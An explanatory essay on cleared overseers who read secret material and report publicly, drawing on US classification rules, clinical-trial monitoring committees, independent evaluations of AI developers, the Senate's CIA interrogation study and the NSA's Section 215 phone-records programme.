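# Oversight bodies that see secret material and report publicly, and what their records suggest for AI

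## The problem of vouching for what cannot be shown

A cleared overseer is a person or body outside an organisation's management that may read its secret material and reports on it to others. The overseen body is the agency, company or trial sponsor whose secrets the overseer reads. In the United States, the intelligence committees of Congress oversee the spy agencies, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes. The FISA Court, which rules mostly in secret on foreign intelligence surveillance, hears from outside lawyers who hold security clearances. Britain gives a similar task to one lawyer, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. In medicine, committees of independent experts monitor clinical trial results that the doctors treating the patients do not see. A few AI companies have recently begun to let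 outside evaluators read internal documents and publish their conclusions.

All of these arrangements face the same problem. An organisation holds evidence that outsiders need in order to judge it, but publishing that evidence would do harm, for example by exposing an informant, spoiling a trial or helping somebody build a weapon. If the organisation publishes nothing, outsiders have only its word. An overseer who reads the evidence in confidence and reports a conclusion gives them a second opinion, but they cannot check that opinion against the evidence either. They must trust the overseer instead of the organisation, which is worthwhile only if they have better grounds for doing so.

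*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone cannot settle whether an AI developer's claims are true, because many details about the safety of the most capable systems are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The paper also objects to companies "checking their own homework". It proposes independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, much as financial auditors have.

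### How US classification works

Classified information is information whose disclosure a government restricts by law to protect national security. In the United States, the president writes most of the rules. According to *The Protection of Classified Information*, by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, Franklin D. Roosevelt issued an order in 1940 that let officials protect information about military and naval installations, and later presidents continued to set the rules by executive order. The modern rules come from Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

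An official may classify information at one of three levels: Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt.

Anyone who wants to read the material must normally meet three conditions. An agency head or a delegate must find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Members of Congress need no clearance, because their office gives them access, but their committee staff do need one. Agencies can restrict access further for what the order calls special access programs. At the Information Security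 Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, only the director may be allowed to see the most sensitive of these programs.

Under Obama's order, anyone who summarises or quotes classified material must also carry its markings over into the new document. An overseer's report on Top Secret files is therefore usually Top Secret itself. Before the public can read it, officials must conduct a declassification review to decide which classified passages may be released. They may withhold facts that are harmless individually if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

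It matters a great deal who may declassify information. Usually the power rests with the agency where the information originated, and it can be used by the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated it. The Director of National Intelligence can also release intelligence after consulting the agency concerned, and the president can release anything that originated in the executive branch. Congress has its own procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The Senate intelligence committee may vote to disclose information in the public interest. The president then has five days to object in writing, and if the president objects, the full Senate considers the question in closed session. The House has a similar rule. A private citizen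 can ask an agency to review a particular document and can appeal a refusal, eventually to a panel that includes representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Justice.

Obama's order forbids officials from keeping anything classified to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But the official who first applies this rule usually works for the agency that would be embarrassed. When a secret still meets the standard for classification but the public has a strong interest in it, the agency head weighs that interest against the need for secrecy "as an exercise of discretion", and the order gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court. An intelligence agency may therefore have the first say over which parts of its overseer's criticism the public will read.

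A redaction, a passage removed from a document before publication, usually appears as a black bar or a labelled gap. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, and at what level, so a reviewer can cut one paragraph and release the rest. Readers can tell roughly how much is missing, but not whether the missing lines held an informant's name or a fact that would have changed the conclusion. An overseer who has seen the full and public versions can vouch for the cuts as well as the contents. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this for a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, comparing both drafts and finding the redactions justified on balance.

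### Blinded trials, trade secrets and AI safety details

Medical researchers, by contrast, keep secrets to prevent expectations from biasing their results. In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the new treatment and which get a placebo or the usual care. In a blinded trial, the participants, and usually their doctors, do not know who got which treatment. A patient who knows she has the real drug may report feeling better because she expects to, and a doctor who knows may interpret an ambiguous scan more favourably.

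A trial's interim results also need to be kept secret. Early differences between the groups fluctuate by chance, and if they became known, doctors might stop enrolling patients and participants might drop out, which could leave the trial unable to answer its question. Somebody still has to check the results in case the drug is killing people. Sponsors of many large trials give that job to a data monitoring committee (DMC), whose independent experts see unblinded data (results that show which participants received which treatment) while the trial runs. The secrecy is meant to end with the trial, when the investigators can open the results and everybody can see what the committee saw.

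A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process. The two main tests in US law are that the information has economic value because competitors do not generally know it, and that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Protection requires no advance approval and has no fixed end date, but it ends if the information is published. Even a company with no wrongdoing to conceal therefore has a reason to prefer review under a nondisclosure agreement to public disclosure.

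AI developers withhold safety details on a mixture of these grounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could be useful to malicious actors and that some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The grounds are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could speed up other AI developers. Somebody who thinks AI is advancing too fast may see a public benefit in that, but a company that cared only about its lead would want the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration decided a given cut. State secrecy is entering the field too, since a June 2026 White House executive order directs agencies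 to set up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

### Five questions about an overseer

Although the evidence is secret, much about the overseer is usually public. Outsiders can use this information to decide how far to trust what the overseer says, and five questions matter most in that decision.

1. What can the body see? Some overseers have the run of the files, and others see what the overseen body chooses to hand over. A person who has read a selection can vouch for it honestly and still be wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues build a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" largely around this point. At the lower levels the auditor leans on what the company supplies; at the highest, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

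2. Who appoints it, and who can remove it? An overseer who serves at the pleasure of the overseen body has a reason to be gentle. Money can have the same effect, and for that reason Anthropic lists among its requirements that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

3. Who decides what it may publish? A power to cut a source's name is very different from a power to cut a finding. It also makes a difference whether the overseer may at least announce that somebody has removed something, and whether the missing passage mattered to the conclusion.

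4. Did it leak? Every additional reader is an additional way for a secret to escape, and agencies and companies alike use this as an argument for keeping overseers out. The overseers' actual record is the best evidence on the point, though imperfect evidence, since investigators often fail to trace a leak to its source.

5. What later showed whether it was right? Declassified files can settle this, as can court rulings, leaked documents and the final results of a trial. But the overseer must have committed to something definite in the first place. Later facts can refute "we found no case in which officials misused the data". They can hardly refute "the programme has robust safeguards".

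### Stating a conclusion, showing the evidence, allowing a check

An overseer can state a conclusion, show the evidence for it, or let outsiders check it, and readers have to take less on trust at each step. While a drug trial is running, for example, the monitoring committee may tell the sponsor only its conclusion that the trial should continue. When the investigators later publish the number of deaths in each group, readers can judge for themselves whether the drug looks safe. If the investigators also share the anonymised patient records, an outside statistician can rerun the analysis and may find a mistake in it.

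*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that third-party investigations of AI companies should aim to show as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. When evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Publishing the evidence and methods makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent.

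This argument is especially strong where a field has no agreed standards. A financial auditor's one-page opinion can carry a lot of information because the auditor has applied accounting rules that anybody can look up. No comparable rules exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, as Cotra points out, so a one-line verdict on that question mostly conveys the evaluator's personal judgment.

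The reasons for secrecy and a lack of time both limit how much an oversight body can publish. When METR investigated a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. She may well be right, but that reader could not have repeated the work.

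A conclusion can also be right even if the argument for it is poor, and a bare verdict does not show this. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its then-current models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the report. Someone told only that METR agreed would have thought the report was stronger than METR did.

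### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

It is hard to know how often cleared overseers are right. Researchers can count only the cases in which the facts came out, and those cases are not a random sample, because a failure of secret oversight stays hidden for as long as the material stays secret.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose overseers give 1,000 assurances and 100 are wrong, a true failure rate of one in ten. Leaks and inquiries expose half of the wrong ones, because scandal attracts attention, but only one in twenty of the sound ones is ever publicly confirmed. The known record then holds 50 failures and 45 successes, and overseers seem to fail more than half the time. If the two rates are reversed, because agencies release files that flatter them and withhold the rest, the record holds 5 failures and 450 successes, and overseers seem to fail about once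 in ninety cases.

Both kinds of distortion occur, and it is hard to say which is stronger. The public knows a lot about what intelligence agencies told their overseers on a few subjects, above all the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, which a Senate committee investigated for years, and the bulk collection of phone records, which a contractor leaked. People dug into those subjects because they suspected something was wrong. But when an overseer misses an abuse, neither the overseer nor the agency has much wish to make it public.

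Secret records become public only slowly. Obama's order automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, so records from 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, reach that date on 31 December 2026. Agencies can exempt material that would, for example, identify a human source, weaken an intelligence method still in use or expose US code-making and code-breaking. A large share of what overseers of surveillance programmes read falls into categories like these. Clinical trials come much closer to providing a fair sample of overseers' judgments, because investigators normally publish the results whether or not the monitoring committee judged well. Some trials, though, are never published.

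The public learned of a gap in one reassuring AI risk report only six months after it was published. In February 2026 Anthropic released a report that rated the risk from its models as very low, and in August it revised that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging that would ordinarily have revealed the fault. Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other such undiscovered problems were now more likely.

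The February report was Anthropic's own assessment, but an outside overseer who relied on the same logs would have had the same blind spot. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic found it and chose to disclose it. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have looked and kept quiet. In each case, a count of known failures would make Anthropic look worst.

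## The Senate's report on CIA detention and interrogation

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than five years comparing what the CIA told its overseers about its detention and interrogation programme with the agency's internal records. As a result, the public knows unusually well what those overseers were told. The committee has more formal power than almost any other overseer with access to secret material. It can subpoena documents, and the Senate's rules allow it to publish secrets over a president's objection. Even so, it spent most of 2014 bargaining with the executive branch over how much of its criticism of the CIA it could publish.

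### The committees and what they may see

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the House and Senate armed services committees oversaw the CIA. Their oversight was nominal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, and Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. That changed after journalists reported that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War and had been active around elections in Chile. In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary investigating committee, the Senate's under Frank Church and the House's under Otis Pike. Church's committee found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and tried to have the Cuban leader Fidel Castro assassinated. It published its report on assassination plots that November, although President Gerald Ford had asked it not to.

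The Senate then created a permanent committee on 19 May 1976, when it adopted Senate Resolution 400 by 72 votes to 22 (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The House followed in 1977.

The resolution's text, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, allows the committee up to 15 members and gives the majority party one more seat than the minority, however large its lead in the Senate. The party leaders choose the committee's members, so the agencies it oversees have no say. The committee can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. It also decides its staff's security clearances, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence.

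The executive branch must by law keep the committees "fully and currently informed", but in practice it can limit the most sensitive briefings to a few leaders. For the first four years of the interrogation programme, the CIA briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee. The other members first heard about it in September 2006, a few hours before President George W. Bush announced it on television.

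### The power to publish over a president's objection

Section 8 of the resolution sets out how the Senate can publish classified information in the public interest. Any committee member can force a committee vote within five days. The committee must consult the Senate's two party leaders before notifying the president. To stop publication, the president must personally certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The committee, or the two leaders together, can then take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in open session. The Senate may order publication, forbid it or leave the decision to the committee.

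A president who loses that vote has little recourse. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecutions and lawsuits over their legislative work. But the executive branch maintains that the committee must submit its reports for declassification review before publishing them. Just Security's *State of play of the SSCI report on the CIA interrogation program* found no obvious legal basis for that view.

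The committee seems never to have completed the procedure. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had used it in nearly 40 years, and Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, concluded that the full Senate had apparently never held such a vote. Two committee members, Ron Wyden and Tom Coburn, told the newspaper they had not known about the power, although Wyden had spent two years trying to start a public debate about the bulk collection of phone records. In 2003, Bob Graham, a former chairman, asked the committee to release part of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Its leaders refused without a vote, citing intelligence officials' testimony. The government released most of that material in 2016.

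One reason for restraint is that a committee that published secrets against the president's wishes might find agencies less willing to share others later. Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group called the Center for National Security Studies, argued that the power to publish is still useful in negotiations over what to release. But the threat of publication works only if the other side thinks somebody might carry it out, and some of the people who were supposed to make that threat didn't know the power existed.

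The House intelligence committee used the House's parallel rule in early 2018, when it voted to publish two rival memos, one Republican and one Democratic, about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump declassified the Republican memo. According to Point of Order's *The HPSCI Russia Report, Reconsidered*, the White House neither declassified the Democratic memo nor objected in the way the rule requires. It treated the vote as a request for declassification, which left the decision with the president.

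### From destroyed videotapes to a 6,963-page study

In a speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who became the committee's chairman in 2009, explained that the Senate inquiry began with missing evidence. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first coercive interrogations. The committee had not known the tapes existed. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told senators that written cables from the prisons were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes and offered to let staff read them.

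Two staff members spent months of nights and weekends at the CIA reading the original cables. By early 2009 they had found that the interrogations were far harsher than the agency had described. The senators had heard briefings on the programme for more than two years without learning this, and they learned it now only because Hayden's offer covered the cables. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

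The committee wanted the CIA to deliver its records to the Senate. Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor, instead offered access at a CIA-leased building in northern Virginia, on a CIA-run computer network with a section for the committee's own work. CIA contractors read every page, often several times, before the staff could see it. The agency eventually provided more than six million pages, without an index. But the staff did get unredacted documents, with true names and the locations of secret prisons, after the committee threatened a subpoena.

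In 2010 some of the documents disappeared from the committee's section. By Feinstein's account, CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed technicians, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. An internal CIA board put the number removed at 926 in its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). The board explained that the CIA had handed the documents over before anyone had checked whether the president might claim executive privilege, the right to keep some internal advice from Congress. The agency later returned most of them.

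The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012 and sent it to the executive branch for comment. The CIA took six months to reply. After further revisions the study reached 6,963 pages, with about 38,000 footnotes.

### The search of the committee's computers

While working through the records, the staff had found drafts of an internal CIA summary, now known as the Panetta review. Feinstein said the review acknowledged significant wrongdoing and supported the committee on points that the CIA's official reply disputed. Staff members took a printed portion to the Senate because they feared it would disappear as other documents had. The CIA regarded the review as privileged. Two of its lawyers suspected a security breach, and in January 2014 they had technicians look through the committee's section of the network.

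The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that five CIA employees, two lawyers and three technicians, had improperly accessed the Senate staff's files or caused others to do so. Security officers had also run a keyword search of all the staff's emails on the network and read some of them, after the CIA's director, John Brennan, had ordered the agency to stop. The agency had reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, but the inspector general found no factual support for the accusation. The acting general counsel who made it had been chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the Senate's study.

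Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, as Dilanian reported for the Associated Press. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. The CIA's accountability board then rejected most of the inspector general's conclusions and recommended no discipline. It pointed out that each time the staff logged on, they clicked through a warning that the CIA might monitor them. It also found that the security officers had seen only five emails, none of them important.

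The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), the fuller version of its findings, relied on a "common understanding" set out in letters between Feinstein and Panetta. The board thought that no such understanding covered a suspected security breach. The inspector general and the board both accepted that the committee and the CIA had never signed an agreement on who could look at what. The committee and the CIA had wanted to start work quickly and had settled problems as they came up, on a computer system that the CIA owned.

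### The redactions

On 3 April 2014 the committee voted to send the 480-page executive summary and 20 findings to President Obama for declassification. Committee staff put the vote at 11 to 3, but Feinstein later put it at 12 to 3. The committee did not invoke section 8. In July, Wyden raised the possibility of invoking it if the administration stalled, according to Roll Call's *Wyden Ponders Release of CIA Torture Report Without White House Consent* (2014). Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) argued that Feinstein had ceded the decision to the executive branch by acting as if section 8 did not exist.

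The reviewers returned the summary on 1 August with about 15 per cent of the text blacked out. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, was confident that the public would still get "a full view" of the report. In *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report*, Clapper (2014) noted that half of the redactions were in footnotes. But the footnotes mattered, because they cited the CIA records on which the whole study rested. In a statement reproduced in *Senator Feinstein* (Bennett, 2014), Feinstein objected that the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts" and said that she would not publish until the committee was satisfied.

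Negotiations took another four months and covered more than 400 requests from the committee. They reduced the redacted share to just under 7 per cent, and the committee published the summary on 9 December 2014.

These percentages are a poor measure of how much of the argument a reader could follow, as the dispute over pseudonyms shows. The study used the names SWIGERT and DUNBAR for two psychologists whom the CIA had hired as contractors. According to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (Feinstein, 2014), they drew up the list of coercive techniques, used them on detainees, judged whether the same detainees were psychologically fit for more, and evaluated the programme. The CIA paid them and their company more than $80 million. Replacing each pseudonym with a black bar would have removed only a few dozen words and left all of these facts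 on the page. But readers could not have told that the same two people had done all of it, so they would have missed the conflict of interest.

Those two pseudonyms stayed in the report. The dispute was over pseudonyms for the CIA's own officers. The agency had supplied these to protect the officers, but then wanted to black them out. A CIA spokesman told The Intercept that a pseudonym gives little protection once readers can connect it with dates and places. This argument is serious because a pseudonym lets readers, including a foreign intelligence service, trace one person through a long document.

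Other redactions affected the study's central claim, that intelligence the CIA credited to coercion had come from other sources, such as intercepted communications. Reason (2014) reported that the August redactions hid some of those sources. Readers would have been told that the CIA was wrong about where it got this intelligence, but not always where it had come from.

### The CIA as judge of a report about itself

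The CIA had classified most of the underlying records, so under the usual rules it was the natural choice to review the report for declassification, even though the report was about the CIA itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countering CIA's Conflict of Interest in Declassification* called this an obvious conflict of interest, because the agency would help decide whether the public could read that some of its officers had been brutal and lawless. *Report on Bush-era war on terror may further divide Congress, CIA* (Klapper and Braun, 2014) reported that congressional aides worried more specifically that officials who had worked in the interrogation unit might take part in the review. Britain has a similar problem, because its prime minister can keep material out of the reports of Parliament's intelligence committee.

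J. William Leonard, who had overseen the government's classification system under Bush, thought the fear was justified. He said the CIA habitually opened such negotiations with a ridiculous position and settled for a merely outrageous one. In this case, he wrote, the agency had redacted information that another Senate committee had already published in 2009.

There are still good reasons to consult the CIA, though they do not require giving it the final decision. Only its officers know which harmless-looking details would identify a source or a country that had hosted a prison, and a reviewer without that knowledge might expose somebody by accident. *CIA Seeks More Time to Declassify Interrogation Documents* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a court filing in which the government also said it needed time to consult other agencies and protect American staff abroad.

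Feinstein asked the White House to lead the review, and Clapper's office ran it, with the CIA as one of several participants. Another possible remedy was the Public Interest Declassification Board, a panel of people from outside the government that advises the president. In 2006 senators asked it to review redactions in two reports on pre-war intelligence about Iraq, but the board doubted that it could act without White House permission. Congress later changed the law so that a committee could ask the board directly for a review, but as of April 2014 none had. The board can only recommend, but its recommendation could make it politically easier for a president to overrule an agency.

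The redactions decreased in 2014 because the overseer had written the text and knew what had been blacked out. Someone who requests a document under a freedom of information law usually has to guess whether a redaction is reasonable, but Feinstein could name the ones she objected to and refuse to publish until the administration reversed them. Her time was limited, however, because Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2014 and would take over the committee in January. Senate Democrats suspected the CIA of waiting for the handover, which the agency denied.

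### What the CIA had told its overseers

The published summary describes the CIA's detention of at least 119 people. The committee found that the agency had wrongfully held at least 26 of them under its own standard for detention. It concluded that coercion had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had treated prisoners much more brutally than it had admitted. It also found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to nearly everyone responsible for overseeing it.

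Graham, then the committee's chairman, asked questions after his first briefing in September 2002, and the CIA put him off until he left the post. In May 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a senior CIA official, John McLaughlin, testified that the agency's interrogations were nothing like that. In September 2006 Hayden mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful. The cables describe 17 days of nonstop interrogation and abuse of one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002.

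The CIA also gave other overseers inaccurate or incomplete information. It told the Justice Department that interrogators would start with the mildest technique, that they would not repeat techniques excessively, and that medical staff could stop a session. Government lawyers relied on these assurances in declaring the programme legal, but the committee found that interrogators had not routinely kept any of them. The agency also withheld information from its own inspector general. According to CIA records, it did not fully explain the techniques to President Bush until April 2006. It at first kept them from Colin Powell, the secretary of state, because officials feared he would "blow his stack".

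The committee's best evidence concerns 20 successes that the CIA had cited to show that coercion worked. The agency claimed that each depended on information that was "otherwise unavailable". Staff checked all 20 against the records and rejected every one. In each case, the government already had the intelligence from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part, or the supposed plot had posed no real threat. The committee tested only the specific claim that the CIA had made to its overseers, so anyone with the documents could easily check the finding. It did not claim that detainees had never provided useful intelligence.

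### The CIA's reply and the dissent

In its 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly at first but maintained that it had fixed the problems by early 2003. The committee thought they had lasted until the programme ended. The agency also admitted that some of its statements to overseers had been wrong, but denied that it had set out to deceive them. It said that interrogations of prisoners who had been coerced had produced intelligence that helped to stop attacks. In its view, no one could know whether interrogators could have got the same intelligence another way.

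That last argument has some merit. Showing that a fact was already in a file does not prove that analysts would have noticed it or understood its importance without a prisoner's confirmation. But if nobody can know what would have happened without coercion, the CIA had no basis for its earlier assurance to the Justice Department that coercion was necessary.

Six Republicans signed a 167-page dissent. Document Afterlives, an online archive, lists them as Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, and Senators Burr, Risch, Coats, Rubio and Coburn. They objected that the investigators had interviewed nobody. Feinstein said that a criminal inquiry into the programme was under way, so the CIA would not tell its employees to cooperate and anyone who talked might have increased their legal risk. She added that the staff had the CIA inspector general's records of earlier interviews with many of the same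 people, including the former director George Tenet. This is a reasonable answer for most of the period, but the Justice Department closed its inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study and more than two years before it published the summary. The investigators could have used some of that time to ask officials why they had made statements that the cables contradicted, since documents can show that a statement was false much more easily than they can show that the speaker knew it was.

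The dissenters also disputed the committee's account of particular cases. The committee said that Abu Zubaydah gave up information about José Padilla, an American suspected of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb", before the CIA used its coercive techniques on him. The dissenters, like the CIA, pointed out that interrogators were already depriving him of sleep, which the agency later put on its list of approved techniques. This weakens any claim that he talked without coercion, but it does not show that the waterboarding and confinement that followed in August produced the information, since he had provided it in April.

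### Why the full study is still secret

The published summary is about one-fourteenth as long as the full study. In 2014, Feinstein decided not to seek declassification of the rest because reviewing more than 6,000 pages would have delayed the summary. She expected it to be released later, but Richard Burr, one of the dissenters, became chairman in January 2015 and asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study. Several agencies did so in 2017.

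The Freedom of Information Act lets anybody request records from federal agencies, but it does not cover Congress, so the courts had to decide whether an agency's copy of the study was an agency record or a congressional one. In 2009 the committee had insisted in a letter that everything it wrote on the CIA's network would remain congressional property, because it wanted to stop the agency from taking control of its work. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the full study, the CIA relied on that letter in the *Declaration of Neal Higgins* (Higgins, 2015). The courts sided with the CIA, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the committee's own condition helped keep its study from the public.

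A journalist then sued the committee itself, arguing that the common law gives the public a right to see such records. He lost in June 2024, as he reported for The Intercept. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the study is a legislative document and that the Speech or Debate Clause protects it from forced disclosure. The clause would also protect senators who chose to publish the study. Later that year, the federal appeals court in New York ruled against a law professor who had sued for an agency's copy.

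The committee could still vote to publish the full report, and a president could still declassify it. Otherwise, the next opportunity is in 2029, when the public can begin to request the copy that Obama placed in his presidential papers. Officials will be able to withhold whatever is still classified.

### Have the committees kept secrets?

The best-known leak happened before the permanent committees existed. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 not to release the final report of Pike's committee until the president had cleared it. Somebody gave a copy to Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, and in February the Village Voice, a New York weekly, printed long extracts. The House ethics committee investigated for months but never identified the source.

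Senator Patrick Leahy admitted in July 1987 that he had let a reporter read a draft report on secret arms sales to Iran, which the Senate committee had voted not to publish. He had been the committee's vice chairman and had already given up his seat on it. The draft was unclassified, so he had not revealed a state secret, but he had broken the committee's confidence.

James Wolfe, the Senate committee's head of security for almost three decades, was among the staff Feinstein thanked for helping with the interrogation study. He pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with journalists and received a two-month sentence. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

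Part of the interrogation study leaked in April 2014, when the McClatchy newspapers published its main findings eight months before the official release. By then the White House, the CIA, the Justice Department and Clapper's office had received copies, so the source may not have worked for the Senate.

Investigators often fail to trace leaks, so the true number of cases may be higher. Still, the known cases are few for committees that have handled secrets for half a century, and only the leak of the Pike report clearly put a large classified document into print. Edward Snowden, who disclosed far more in 2013, was a National Security Agency contractor. No copy of the full interrogation study is known to have leaked.

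## What overseers said about NSA phone records, and what came out

For seven years the FISA Court secretly allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather records of most Americans' phone calls. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian revealed the programme, using a document Edward Snowden had leaked. Officials had already told judges, Congress and the public a good deal about how the government used its powers. After the leak the government declassified court rulings, PCLOB published a long report, and two appeals courts considered whether the programme was legal. Outsiders can now compare what officials said with what was true.

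### What the NSA collected

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest public description of the program. The board wrote it after reading classified court opinions and watching a demonstration at the NSA. Every day, certain phone companies sent the agency nearly all their call records, which listed the two numbers, the time and the length of each call. Such records are called metadata because they describe a communication without including its content. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States. The records did not include names, but the government had other ways to find them. The NSA kept the records for five years.

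An analyst had to start a search from a "seed", usually a phone number, that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those numbers, and the contacts of that second group. If each number has 75 new contacts, one seed leads to 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000 numbers.

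The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year the court let it copy the results of all searches from seeds into a separate store, where analysts could look up numbers that were not under suspicion. PCLOB calculated that the store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. Its figure is probably too high because it assumes that the chains never overlap, but it shows how little the rule about seeds limited what analysts could see.

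### The secret reading of Section 215

The collection began in late 2001 on President Bush's authority alone. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed a related wiretapping programme, and the phone companies grew uneasy about handing over records without a court order. The government then looked for a law that would let a court compel them. It chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, which let the FBI ask the FISA Court to order a business to produce "any tangible things". From March 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

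Few readers would have guessed that these words covered everybody's phone calls. In their secret application, government lawyers argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others and that investigators could not know in advance which ones mattered. They said the NSA could trace a suspect's contacts only if it already had the records in bulk, so all the records were relevant, including the great majority that had nothing to do with terrorism. On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order that gave no reasons for accepting this argument. The court renewed the programme about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining its basis in Section 215 until August 2013.

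The government did not discuss some obvious difficulties in its legal memorandum. Section 215 provides for records to go to the FBI, but the phone records went to the NSA. The government also cited nothing in the section that allowed a court to make a company hand over records it had not yet created. A separate privacy law forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not on the list. The government raised that problem with the court only in late 2008. The court heard only from government lawyers, so nobody had the job of arguing the other side.

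### What the public heard before June 2013

Officials and committee leaders assured the public that all three branches of government oversaw this kind of surveillance. Congress had passed the law and received briefings, judges approved the orders, and executive branch lawyers checked that the agencies obeyed them. Justice Department officials repeatedly compared Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, an ordinary tool for obtaining documents in a criminal investigation.

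Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, two Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, knew what this comparison left out and called it misleading in a letter to the attorney general, quoted in Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011). They could not explain why it was misleading because the government had classified its interpretation of the law.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall had already tried to warn the Senate in May 2011, when it was about to extend Section 215 for another four years. *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), published by Wyden's office, gives the text of his speech. He said that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the act. He also said that there were almost two Patriot Acts, and that many of his colleagues had not read the one that mattered.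 Udall went further, and Time quoted him as saying that Section 215 allowed the government to collect records on law-abiding Americans "without any connection to terrorism or espionage".

The two senators proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the official interpretation without describing any particular programme. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that the Senate moved to end the debate without letting them offer it. Feinstein, the committee's chairman, acknowledged on the Senate floor that they had raised "a serious and important point", according to a transcript on the blog emptywheel (2011). She promised a committee hearing, and Wyden and Udall agreed to pursue the matter there first.

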